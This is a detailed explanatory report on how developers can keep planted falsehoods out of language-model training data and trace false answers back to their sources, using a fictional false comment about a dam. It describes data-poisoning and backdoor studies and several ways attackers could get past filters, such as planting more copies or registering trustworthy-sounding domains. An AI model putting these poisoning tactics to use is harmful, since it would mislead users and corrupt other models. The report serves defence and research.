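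A site's rating also hides differences between its pages. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reports that the creators of Learn2Discern, a test of how well language models judge news sources, acknowledge as a limitation that a source's credibility depends on the claim. A local newspaper might cover council meetings very well and engineering poorly, and its rating would not measure the reliability of reader comments on its site.

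*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, calls decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient". It suggests, as Carlini and colleagues had, that a developer might instead accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would need to control many of them.

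Checking a claim by counting the sites that agree with it works badly for news. The Pravda network republishes the same stories on many sites, so its claims could pass, while a true report that appeared only in a local newspaper would fail. Agreement is evidence only when the sources are independent. Source records could help a developer judge independence by showing whether the sites shared a server or all appeared in the same month.

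### Separating comments from articles

None of these methods would remove the comment about the dam, because they all treat the newspaper's page as one item from one source. Graf and colleagues make three suggestions that address comments directly, but they did not test them, and nobody else appears to have published a test.

They first suggest changing how software extracts text from a page. Comment sections usually have recognisable markers in a page's code. The software could use these to delete the comments, or to store them separately and filter them more strictly. WordPress, a program for running websites, accounts for 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues detected, so a tool that recognised its layout could cover most of them.

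This is the method most likely to catch the dam comment. The developer has to apply it before discarding the page's code, since plain text doesn't show where the article ends and the comments begin. A developer that starts from a ready-made text dataset would need each page's address and capture date to find the original in the archive. Deleting all comments would also remove useful material, such as readers' corrections and answers to technical questions. An attacker could submit guest articles instead of comments.

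Graf and colleagues also suggest flagging pages that let people post without an account, so that the developer can give those pages less weight. In a collection of a billion pages, about 34 million would have comments, and fewer than a quarter of those would allow anonymous comments. The developer would therefore flag up to 8.5 million pages, including many accurate articles with open comment forms. Requiring an account does little to stop attackers anyway, because they can often create one for free.

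Finally, a developer could compare snapshots of the same page and flag pages with new comments. This would reveal the dam comment if Common Crawl had captured the article both before and after the reader posted it, but often it will have captured the page only once. The flag alone is weak evidence of false content, because honest comments are also new at some point. It would be stronger evidence if the same claim appeared under fifty articles in one week.

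These ideas should not be difficult to test. Graf and colleagues already plant comments in archived pages and run the pages through a developer's filters, so they could add each defence and count how many planted and honest comments it removed. Existing filters hardly separate the two. In their experiment, 5.5% of pages with planted comments got through, compared with 7.2% of pages with the original comments.

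### Telling the model where text came from

A developer could also keep doubtful pages and label them, in the hope that the model learns which sources to believe. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures how well models judge sources, models without such labels have to tell sources apart mainly by style. This gives well-written falsehoods an advantage.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They left the names out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. They tested models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and one with 1.6 billion performed as well on average as a model trained normally on 50% more text. *Beyond URLs* reports that domain names alone help less than full web addresses, another reason for developers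 to keep the full address.

Training a model on documents labelled with their web addresses can improve its performance, but may not make it better at judging sources. Gao and colleagues got similar benefits when they replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, and concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. They also improved some answers by putting an invented web address before the question, so an attacker might benefit from registering a domain with a trustworthy name.

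Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, came closer to testing truthfulness. They had a small language model read each page and its address, then label the type of source, the type of content and how quickly the information would go out of date. They took Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model and trained it on another 8 billion tokens with these labels. Then they tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, and varied the label in front of each question:

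| Label in front of the question | Score |
|---|---|
| Personal opinion on social media | 34.75% |
| Opinion on the forum 4chan | 35.07% |
| Discussion on the forum Reddit | 35.35% |
| No label | 36.61% |
| Official documentation | 37.89% |
| Official list of frequently asked questions | 40.39% |

The model had evidently learned that some kinds of source are more accurate than others. But it scored highest only when the question came with a label, which ordinary users don't supply. Without a label, it scored just 1.4 points higher than a model Li and colleagues trained on the same text without labels. The result also may not carry over to a new lie about one dam, because TruthfulQA covers popular myths, which many websites debunk.

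In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether a model believes new statements more readily when they come from a source that has been right before. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and wrote statements linking each alias to a person. Every statement began with one of two meaningless tags, which stood in for sources. Statements with one tag always agreed with the other training examples, and statements with the second tag never did.

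The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same tags, without any examples that could confirm or contradict them. The model absorbed more from statements with the tag that had been reliable. The effect was small in the main experiment, which used a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Among smaller models, it was noticeable only in those with at least about 1 billion parameters, so it may be stronger in commercial models, which are far larger. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar result with two fictional news outlets. After further training, models tended to repeat what the more accurate outlet had said.

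Two further results from Krasheninnikov and colleagues are less encouraging about using labels against planted text. The model absorbed false statements with a mostly reliable tag more than true statements with an unreliable one. In another test, it learned more from statements with a new tag than from those with the proven one, which the researchers could not explain. If large models behave the same way, they might learn more from a propaganda site that opened last week than from an established newspaper.

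A label could make the dam comment more misleading. The comment would carry the newspaper's domain name, and Li and colleagues' method also gives each page a single label, so the model would be trained on an anonymous reader's claim as if it were the newspaper's own. To prevent this, the developer would have to separate the comments from the article and label them as comments.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when claims in a prompt conflicted, 13 models consistently favored some types of source over others. That could help a chatbot choose between search results, but only while the sources are in its prompt.

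### Checking the claim itself

A developer can compare what a page states with facts that experts have already checked, instead of asking where the page came from. The best-known test of this approach is a medical study that Alber, Yang and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2025. The researchers planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government health agency. NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of the researchers work, reports that the dataset was the Pile, a large public text collection, and that an AI model wrote the misinformation.

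Alber and colleagues found that poisoning 0.001% of the training tokens made models more harmful. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8%. In Olmo 3's final training mix, 0.001% would be about 59 million tokens, so the result doesn't show that a few poisoned web pages would be enough to make a model more harmful.

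The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, according to TechSpot, a technology news site. This is probably because each benchmark has a fixed set of questions covering a wide field, while the misinformation concerned particular topics. A model can pass a general medical exam and still give dangerous advice about one vaccine. A developer that relies on benchmark scores would therefore have no reason to suspect its training data.

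TechSpot also reports that Alber and colleagues could not repair the models afterwards with instruction tuning or more careful prompts. Graf and colleagues had found that instruction tuning removed most of a model's planted preference for one company over another. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the medical result is a reason not to assume that later training will also remove false statements.

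Alber and colleagues' remedy was to check a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Their software finds the medical terms in an answer and looks for matching links in the graph. If it finds none, it flags the statement as possible misinformation.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful statements, a measure called recall. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision, was 85.7%. Precision is the share of flagged statements that really are harmful, and these two figures imply its value:

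0.857 = 2 × precision × 0.919 ÷ (precision + 0.919), so precision ≈ 0.80

About one warning in five was therefore false, a good result for a medical chatbot, where a doctor could check the flagged answers. But Alber and colleagues screened the models' output, not their training data, so they did not show that the method could keep misinformation out of a model.

A developer could run the same kind of check on web pages before training. It would catch different falsehoods from a check of the source:

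| Page | Check of the source | Check against a medical knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| A new website invents a side effect of a vaccine | Might catch it, because the site has no history | Would probably catch it |
| A respected hospital's website repeats the invention | Would miss it | Would probably catch it |
| A leading journal reports a genuine new side effect | Would keep it | Might wrongly flag it, because the graph is out of date |
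| A reader claims that the dam failed its inspection | Would miss it, because the newspaper is reputable | Would miss it, because the graph covers only medicine |

Checking content works where experts have already written down the facts. It is much harder for news and local affairs, where the page may be the first public record of an event. In the dam example, the developer would need the inspection report, and someone would have to think to look for it.

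### Ten million false alarms

Any automatic filter has a further problem, which comes from the rarity of what it is looking for. Suppose that a developer has a billion pages, 250 of which contain planted falsehoods. Its filter catches all 250 and wrongly flags only 1% of the good pages:

1% × 999,999,750 ≈ 10 million

Only about 1 in 40,000 of the flagged pages would be bad. A reviewer who spent a minute on each page and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years to read them all. To keep false alarms from outnumbering correct flags, the filter could wrongly flag at most one good page in four million.

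The knowledge-graph screen's 80% precision also depends on how common harmful statements were in the test. If half the test statements were harmful, the screen wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. On 10 million medical pages, of which 250 were bad, a screen with the same error rates would catch about 230 of the bad pages but wrongly flag about 2.3 million good ones, reducing its precision to about 0.01%.

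Instead of reading the flagged pages, a developer could delete them all. It would lose only 1% of its data, which is very little compared with the 96% or so of documents that the Olmo 3 team discarded. Deletion could help even if the filter were much less accurate than in the example. If it caught 90% of the bad pages, 25 would remain, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 documents were too few to create their backdoor. But an attacker who knew this could plant 2,500 pages, of which 250 would remain.

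The greater problem is that a filter treating new domains, small websites and open comment sections as unreliable will remove many of the good pages about small towns and unusual subjects. The model would then train on fewer true pages about the dam, and a false page that got through would have more influence.

Combining warning signs would reduce false alarms. If two independent signs each appear on 1% of good pages, both appear on only 0.01%, or 100,000 pages in a billion. The real number would be higher because the signs often occur together, since new websites also tend to be small and unrated. Source records would also let reviewers group flagged pages by website and start with groups that share an owner or a date. They could then examine a few hundred suspicious groups instead of millions of pages.

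### What official guidance recommends

The most detailed official advice on protecting training data is the guidance that the NSA and its partners issued in May 2025. It covers deliberate misinformation as well as tampering, and recommends that organisations:

- use data from authoritative sources as far as possible
- record where data came from and how it changed, in a signed log to which people can add entries but not alter old ones
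- check hashes when they download data, and discard files that don't match
- look for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting a dataset, then sign the version they accept
- ask suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised
- stop a training run if the stored data fails its certificate check, and audit the database

A signed log would help investigators after an attack, because they could trust that nobody had rewritten it. Most of the other steps protect data from tampering after collection, or depend on someone already knowing that the data is bad. A supplier could honestly certify a dataset that contained the dam comment, because nobody had reported the comment as false.

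The guidance acknowledges that crawled web pages are much harder to check, because they have no trusted curator and no original version to hash. The agencies advise organisations that can't check web data properly not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. They call filtering a "best-effort endeavor" for companies that build large models and decline to prescribe a method, but they want these companies to publish evidence that their filters work.

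For inaccurate information, the guidance suggests fact-checking, comparing sources and removing whatever is false, but it does not explain how to do this for billions of pages. Its advice to look for statistically unusual data is better suited to catching gibberish than a false but ordinary-sounding sentence about a dam. It also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' later results suggest that adding more text in general may not help, though adding more true pages about the same subject might.

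The guidance is voluntary. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), only encourages organisations such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, although parts address companies that train large models.

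Some laws require parts of this work, and China's rules come closest to requiring all of it. Developers there must assess their sources, keep collection records and check samples of the data. From December 2027 at the earliest, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require measures against data poisoning in high-risk AI systems, where appropriate, but providers will choose which measures to use. The Act's rule on publishing a summary of training content and California's AB 2013 don't require developers to check hashes, rate sources or screen pages for false claims. Hausenloy and colleagues' plan for mandatory filtering would go further, but no government has adopted it.

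## Tracing a false answer back to the documents behind it

A false claim that gets through a developer's filters may go unnoticed until someone asks a chatbot about it. Suppose a resident asks whether the local dam is safe, and the chatbot answers that the dam failed its last safety inspection. The resident knows that the dam passed and complains to the developer, which asks an investigator to find the cause.

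The investigator should first check whether the chatbot found the claim in a live search, because a search leaves only a few pages to examine. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a tool for examining them that detected more than 90% of attacks on nearly every model in the test. On one of those models, it wrongly flagged just over 10% of harmless cases. If the chatbot repeats the claim with search switched off, the model either learned it in training or made it up.

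If the developer kept a copy of the model from before instruction tuning, the investigator can ask that copy the same question. If it also gives the false answer, the cause is probably in the pretraining data. If it doesn't, the investigator can start with the later training data, which is far smaller. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the final training stages used 1.7 million documents, compared with almost 3.1 billion in pretraining.

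*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides tracing methods into those that mark the data before training and those that infer a source afterwards. Text search and influence functions are of the second kind, so an investigator can use them on an existing model. Source labelling works only if the developer builds it into training.

### Searching the training text

OLMoTrace is a public tool that compares an answer from one of the Allen Institute's models with everything that model was trained on. For OLMo 2 32B, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, made this fast by sorting every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. A program can then look up any phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The tool works in five steps:

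1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, which tend to be long and contain rare words.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and combines extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to words that few documents contain.

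The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer on one server without specialised AI chips. The user can open each document and, for most of the pretraining data, see the address of the original web page.

A matching passage may have nothing to do with the answer. The words "failed its last safety inspection" could match an article about a lift or a school kitchen. Even a page containing the whole claim about the dam might not be where the model learned it, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the answer.

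Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after changing the names in it. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each changed name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared.

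A model rarely repeats a claim in its original words, and the developer may have had another model rewrite the page before training. The investigator should therefore search the final training text as well as the original pages, and look for the dam's name and related words instead of the exact sentence.

Searching by meaning helps with paraphrases, but not always enough. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist and trained nine models on them. They included paraphrases, which counted as correct sources, and decoys that covered the same subject without the facts needed for the answer. Then they asked each model questions and checked whether a correct source appeared among the ten documents that each search method ranked highest:

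| Type of question | Best ordinary search | Ranking model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect, or needing several steps | 12.0% | 17.7% |

The ranking model did better, but Li and colleagues trained it on thousands of answers whose sources they already knew, and an investigator working with a real model seldom has such examples. The ordinary methods mostly compared meanings. None of them was BM25, a keyword search method that might have done better on articles about invented names. For the claim about the dam, a plain search for the dam's name is probably the best place to start.

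### Estimating what each document changed

To find out whether a document caused an answer, a developer could remove it, train the model again and ask the same question. Doing this for every document would take billions of training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as follows, with the notation slightly simplified:

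I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is a training document, and q is the question together with the false answer.
- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. A low loss on q means that the model is likely to give the false answer.
- ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are gradients. Each is a list with one number for every weight in the model, and the number shows how the loss on that text would change if the weight changed slightly.
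- H is the Hessian, a table describing how the average loss on the training data curves around the model's final weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the document's gradient into an estimate of how the weights would shift if the document were missing.
- The raised T indicates that the two resulting lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up, giving a single number.

A high positive score means that the model would be less likely to give the false answer without the document.

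The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the loss. Developers rarely train a large model that far. The Hessian is also too large to compute, since a model with 8 billion weights would need a table with 64 quintillion entries. Researchers therefore use approximations, which differ greatly in accuracy.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, tested four methods on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They retrained it 400 times on different parts of a dataset and compared the actual changes in its predictions with the changes each method had estimated. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect estimate:

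| Method | What it needs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A training run with its intermediate states | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few copies of the model saved during training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with gradients compressed to save space | 0.18 |

Strictly speaking, only EK-FAC and TrackStar are influence functions. MAGIC and SOURCE follow the training process, so they can account for what happened during it. The result is a good reason for developers to save copies of a model during training, though MAGIC needs far too much compute to run on the pretraining of a large commercial model.

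The largest published tests cover either a big dataset or a big model, but not both. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used TrackStar on a model with 8 billion parameters and its entire pretraining set of 160 billion tokens. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, reached 70 billion parameters with the Swiss model Apertus, but searched only 3.8 million examples from a later training stage. Their most accurate setting needed 1,335 gibibytes of storage and took about 14 minutes to answer 1,000 queries. Olmo 3's pool of web documents is much larger:

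9.7 billion ÷ 3.8 million ≈ 2,550

If storage and time grew in proportion, the index would fill about 3.4 million gibibytes, and the same 1,000 queries would take 25 days. The developer would also have to compute a gradient for every document beforehand, which is much of the work of training the model again. Finding a few thousand candidates with a text search and calculating influence only for those would take far less computation.

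### Why influence is hard to interpret

The documents that most influence an answer often don't state it. When Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 on questions about facts, BM25 was better at finding passages that contained the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer after one more training step. The two kinds of passage overlapped more with larger models and more data.

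Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, at most 35% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both Paris and France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds mentioned only one of the two. They also cite an earlier experiment on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared in the top 500 only 30% to 55% of the time.

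An influence function might rank accurate articles about other dams above the false comment. Those articles could have taught the model to associate dams with failed inspections, which made the false answer more likely. An investigator who removed the top-ranked pages could delete accurate reporting and leave the comment in place.

Nobody knows the true source of an answer in real training data, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes, so researchers have to plant facts to measure how often this happens. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, to a model with 4 billion parameters. They varied how many differently worded documents stated each fact, then measured what share of those documents each method recovered. With one document per fact, TRAK, another gradient method, recovered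 about 90% and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents, TRAK recovered less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. Adding unrelated documents that looked like the test questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

A campaign that publishes a claim on 50 websites creates the same problem. An influence function estimates the effect of removing one document at a time, and removing one copy changes little if 49 others remain. Yu and colleagues found two other causes of this problem in how the standard methods calculate scores.

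Methods that use gradients to trace a false answer can miss the document that states the claim, for two reasons. First, the usual gradient shrinks as the model grows more confident. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, this gradient equals an alternative gradient, based on the odds, multiplied by (1 − p). When the model is 99% sure of the token, the usual gradient is only a hundredth the size of the alternative, so the words that state a well-learned claim can almost disappear from the calculation. Second, most methods average over all the tokens in a document, so one false sentence in a long article has little effect on the article's score.

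The researchers switched to the odds-based gradient and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. These changes raised the recovery rate of six methods by between 35 and 72 percentage points on average. They should help with comments, which are usually a small part of a page. But BM25 did well throughout the experiment without them, because each invented function had a distinctive name, as the dam does.

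*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a benchmark that found no tracing method to be best in every case. Later training also makes tracing harder, because methods that use only the final model have to estimate the effect of a page that may have been used in training months earlier, before several further stages with different goals.

### Teaching a model to name its sources

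DebugLM avoids the search by training the model to identify which dataset an answer came from. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each dataset its own tag, a new token in the model's vocabulary. They trained the model on two versions of every example, one with the ordinary question and answer and one with a special debug token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Users who don't include the debug token get a normal answer, while a developer who includes it gets the answer and a tag. In effect, the developer installs a backdoor for a useful purpose.

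Mo and colleagues used DebugLM to train two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, in two stages. The models named the right dataset about 96% of the time on average. A small model that read the answers and guessed the dataset did slightly better, at about 98%. DebugLM had the advantage when the researchers allowed only single-letter answers, which left text-comparison methods with almost no text to compare.

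Paraphrasing did not prevent the models from giving the right tag either. For one dataset about fictional authors, the researchers wrote new questions that combined facts in unfamiliar ways, and both models gave the right tag every time. When the researchers replaced that dataset's single tag with 199 tags, one per author, DebugLM still outperformed the methods it was compared with.

When an answer drew on two sources, the researchers asked the model ten times and counted a success if both tags appeared at least once. The models succeeded more than 99% of the time, but the test was generous because extra, incorrect tags did not count against them.

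Nobody appears to have tested DebugLM on falsehoods planted in web pages. The five datasets were small and very different from one another, whereas a developer's web collection is enormous and covers almost every subject. An investigator would learn almost nothing about the dam claim from a "Common Crawl" tag. A tag for each website would be more useful, but Mo and colleagues do not know whether the method works with millions of overlapping sources. Even if it did, the comment would probably have the newspaper's tag.

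The model also predicts the tag rather than retrieving it from a log, so the investigator would have to confirm it by searching the data. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags. A developer can't add the tags to a finished model without training it further.

### Following the claim about the dam

Suppose the investigator works for the developer and has access to its training text, source records and logs. The chatbot gives the false answer with search switched off, and so does the copy of the model saved before instruction tuning. The investigator therefore searches the pretraining text for the dam's name and the word "inspection".

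The search finds 14 pages, of which four say the dam passed and ten say it failed. The investigator could calculate the influence of these 14 pages much more easily than that of billions. To check the result, the developer could train a small model with and without the ten false pages, although a small model may not behave like the large one.

The source records give the ten pages' addresses. One is the local newspaper's article, and the others are on nine small websites. According to the capture dates, the crawler reached the newspaper on 9 March and the other sites in April and May. This suggests that the newspaper's page came first but doesn't prove it, because a crawler can find a copy before the original. The investigator opens the archived article and finds the claim in a reader's comment dated 2 March. Two of the small websites link to it.

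Next, the developer's logs show that all ten pages entered version 4 of its web collection and remained in version 5, and that another model rewrote six of them before training. This explains why a search for the comment's exact words finds only four pages. Finally, the training logs list three models that used version 4 or 5, and a fourth that was trained on practice questions written by one of those three.

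An outsider would have to make the same trace from public records. The table shows what each could supply:

| Link | EU summary | AB 2013 | Data card | C2PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | No | No | No, but the dataset itself may be public | No |
| Web address | Some domain names, but no pages | No | Only if it includes an address list | No, but it may identify who signed the page |
| Capture date | First and last months of the provider's own crawl | A period, which can be many years | Often the month or snapshot | Only the time of signing |
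| Dataset version | Names large public datasets, often without the version | No | Yes, if the creators number their versions | No |
| Affected models | Names the model it was built on and any that wrote synthetic data | No | No | No |

For a closed model, only the developer's private records can show which training passage is behind a false answer. Without that passage, an outsider can't complete the first step of the trace, and the public records are of little use.

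The EU summary is most useful at the last link. Once a developer announces that one of its models learned the false claim, outsiders can look for other models whose summaries list that model as a parent or as a source of synthetic data. A complete AI bill of materials would do this better.

### Open and closed models

For a fully open model, an outsider can do most of this without asking anyone. With OLMo 2 32B, a resident could enter the question on the Allen Institute's public test site, click the highlighted words and read the matching documents within minutes. The dataset names are public, and the resident can use the web address to look for the archived page in Common Crawl. If the claim's wording had changed, the resident could download the data and search it in other ways, though this would take technical skill and a lot of storage.

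Many so-called open models provide only their weights. With Llama or Qwen, a researcher can calculate the influence of a page they already suspect, but has no training set to search. Quirke and colleagues point out that such models usually come without the copies of the model saved during training, so outsiders can't use the most accurate methods on their pretraining.

With a closed model, the resident can only ask more questions. Finding the comment in Common Crawl would not show that the developer had used it. The developer may be able to trace the answer as well as the makers of an open model could, if it has kept its records. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace can work with any model if the company running the model has the full training data.

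### What a developer can do after a trace

The developer should first delete the false comment from its collection and keep the newspaper's article, which may be one of the few accurate pages about the dam. It also needs to find copies that the first search missed. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a method that removes each file it confirms as poisoned and then searches again, until all the remaining candidates appear harmless. For the dam, the second search might use the wording of the nine copies, which the investigator did not know at the start.

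Removing the text from the training data does not change a model already trained on it. The developer would have to train the model again, which nobody is likely to do to correct a false answer about one dam. It is more realistic to leave the text out of the next model's training data.

Retraining without the source documents may not remove the false claim either. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence from Wikipedia that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a new model on the rest. The original model had learned about 660 of the facts they tested. The new model still got roughly 400 of them right, probably because it could guess from related text, although the filter may also have missed some sentences. A model asked whether a dam passed or failed has only two likely answers, so it could easily give the false one without having read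 it.

Better tracing makes data removal more effective. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest for a set of facts and retrained the model, which reduced its accuracy on those facts by 30%. When they used their odds-based gradient and the highest-scoring tokens, accuracy fell by 46%. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that other studies have found that influence scores can poorly predict the effect of removing data.

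Retraining is much cheaper if the problem began in a later stage, because the developer can repeat that stage alone. Quirke and colleagues describe how researchers traced a model's broadly harmful behaviour to particular fine-tuning examples. Removing those examples reduced the behaviour at least as much as removing the ones flagged by a leading harmful-text classifier.

The developer could also correct the model without retraining it from the start, for example by training it further on accurate pages about the dam. It would then have to test many wordings of the question, since a model may answer one correctly and another falsely. Alber and colleagues could not repair their medical models with instruction tuning, which suggests that further training won't always work.

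DebugLM offers a quicker but cruder remedy. A developer can put a dataset's tag in front of a question, and the model will refuse to answer if the question relates to that dataset. In Mo and colleagues' tests, the models refused almost every question about the blocked dataset and almost none about the others. Blocking could limit the harm from a small dataset that turned out to be poisoned. But if the false claim came from a general web collection, blocking that collection would make the model refuse questions about almost anything.

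Finally, the developer can warn others. A useful warning would include the ten web addresses, their capture dates, the wording of the claim and the names of the affected models. Other developers could search their own data for the same pages, and companies that built on the affected models could test them. Neither the EU's rule on public summaries nor AB 2013 requires such a warning.

The warning should separate what the developer knows from what it has estimated. The archived page proves that the newspaper's website carried the false comment in March, but the influence score is only an estimate and does not prove that the comment caused the chatbot's answer. Li and colleagues at Microsoft caution against using attribution results to assign legal responsibility automatically. The developer should also send the warning to the newspaper, so that the newspaper can delete the comment before the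 next crawl. Any developer that later uses Common Crawl's March snapshot will still have to remove the comment from its own copy.

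## What provenance obligations cost developers

The developer in the dam example could trace the false claim because it had kept its training text, source records and logs. Keeping this material costs money, and publishing it exposes developers to lawsuits and the loss of trade secrets. There are few estimates of these costs, and most come from groups that want either stricter or looser rules.

Governments have mostly not estimated what provenance obligations cost developers. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Summary assessment of options* (December 2024) warned that transparency duties would add administrative costs and could raise barriers for small and new firms. The office could not estimate those costs in money, and an earlier consultation had produced almost no figures. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of four possible reforms, still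 gave no monetary estimates.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024), an analysis of the state's training-data bill, is marked "Fiscal: No", meaning that the bill did not need a fiscal committee's review. Such a review would mainly have covered the state's spending. The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act dates from 2021, before EU lawmakers added the duty to publish a summary of training data.

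### Preparing a summary

The closest estimate comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules and wanted to show that developers could afford them. The analysis estimates the cost of complying with the toughest version of the AI Act then under negotiation, using San Francisco salaries to avoid underestimating it.

The Future Society put the cost of documentation and a quality management system (a company's procedures for checking its own compliance) at €360,000 per model, a figure it took from the Commission's 2021 figures for high-risk AI systems. In those figures, documentation alone cost €20,000 to €30,000. With internal and external testing of the model included, compliance cost 1.34% of the investment in a €61 million model and 0.07% for a €2 billion one.

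The Future Society did not price the public summary separately, and the Commission's template did not yet exist. If two legal or operations staff, each on the group's salary figure of €200,000 a year, spent a month on a summary, their time would cost roughly €33,000, or 0.05% of the cheaper model's budget.

At least one developer seems to have needed much less time. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is dated 25 July 2025, the day after the template came out. Hugging Face had an easy case because it trained the model only on public datasets that it could name and link to. It had also contributed to the rival template from Open Future and Mozilla, so it had probably already thought about most of the questions.

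The AI Accountability Lab contacted Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, the group behind Apertus, about their summaries. Both welcomed its analysis, according to the lab's *Updates from Providers!* (2026), but the lab doesn't report how many hours they spent on the summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can complete the form without being overburdened, well-funded companies can too. They are campaigning for disclosure, but they are probably right if only staff time is considered.

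The form takes longer to complete if the company does not know the answers. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* quotes a respondent who thought developers would "merely be keeping a record of what they are doing already", but that is true only of developers that already keep records.

### Storing source records

A source record needs little space. With 200 bytes, a developer could store a web address of about 130 characters, the capture time, a hash, and short codes for the snapshot and filter versions. For ten billion documents, this comes to:

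200 bytes × 10 billion = 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes

That fits on one ordinary hard drive. At an assumed cloud price of $25 per terabyte a month, it would cost $600 a year.

A developer that also wants to know what it deleted needs more storage. Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion documents, and storing a record for each would take about 51 terabytes and cost roughly $15,000 a year. An investigator also needs the training text. At four bytes per token, storing Olmo 3's final mix would take another 24 terabytes and add about $7,000 a year.

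The engineering work would cost far more than the storage, because every program that extracts, filters, merges or rewrites text has to pass the record on. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of that work. Two engineers working for six months at the highest salary in The Future Society's calculation would cost about €425,000, or 0.7% of the €61 million model's budget. Later models could reuse the software.

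Technology companies told the UK government that disclosing individual works would be far more expensive. One web page can contain several works with different owners, and the page often does not name the owners. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, said that software could not identify works accurately without people checking the results.

These are good objections to a copyright register, but they hardly apply to source records, because a crawler collects the main entries automatically and nobody has to work out who owns the newspaper's photographs. Records for tracing falsehoods should therefore cost much less than the records many copyright holders want.

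### Rebuilding records for old models

The cost of reconstructing old records depends on what the developer kept. If it saved the text but discarded the addresses, it could extract Common Crawl's pages again and look for matches. Suppose that one machine can process 1,000 pages a second. For the 252.6 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers started with, the work would take:

252.6 billion ÷ 1,000 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 70,000 machine-hours

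At an assumed $1 an hour, searching an archive for the sources of the text would cost $70,000. The search would miss pages that a model had rewritten, and might find several possible sources for text that many sites had copied. If the developer had run its own crawler and deleted the original pages, it might have no archive to search.

The European Commission accepts gaps in older models' summaries if filling them would be a disproportionate burden. It has not set a threshold for "disproportionate", so providers can judge this for themselves.

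### Checking the data and retraining

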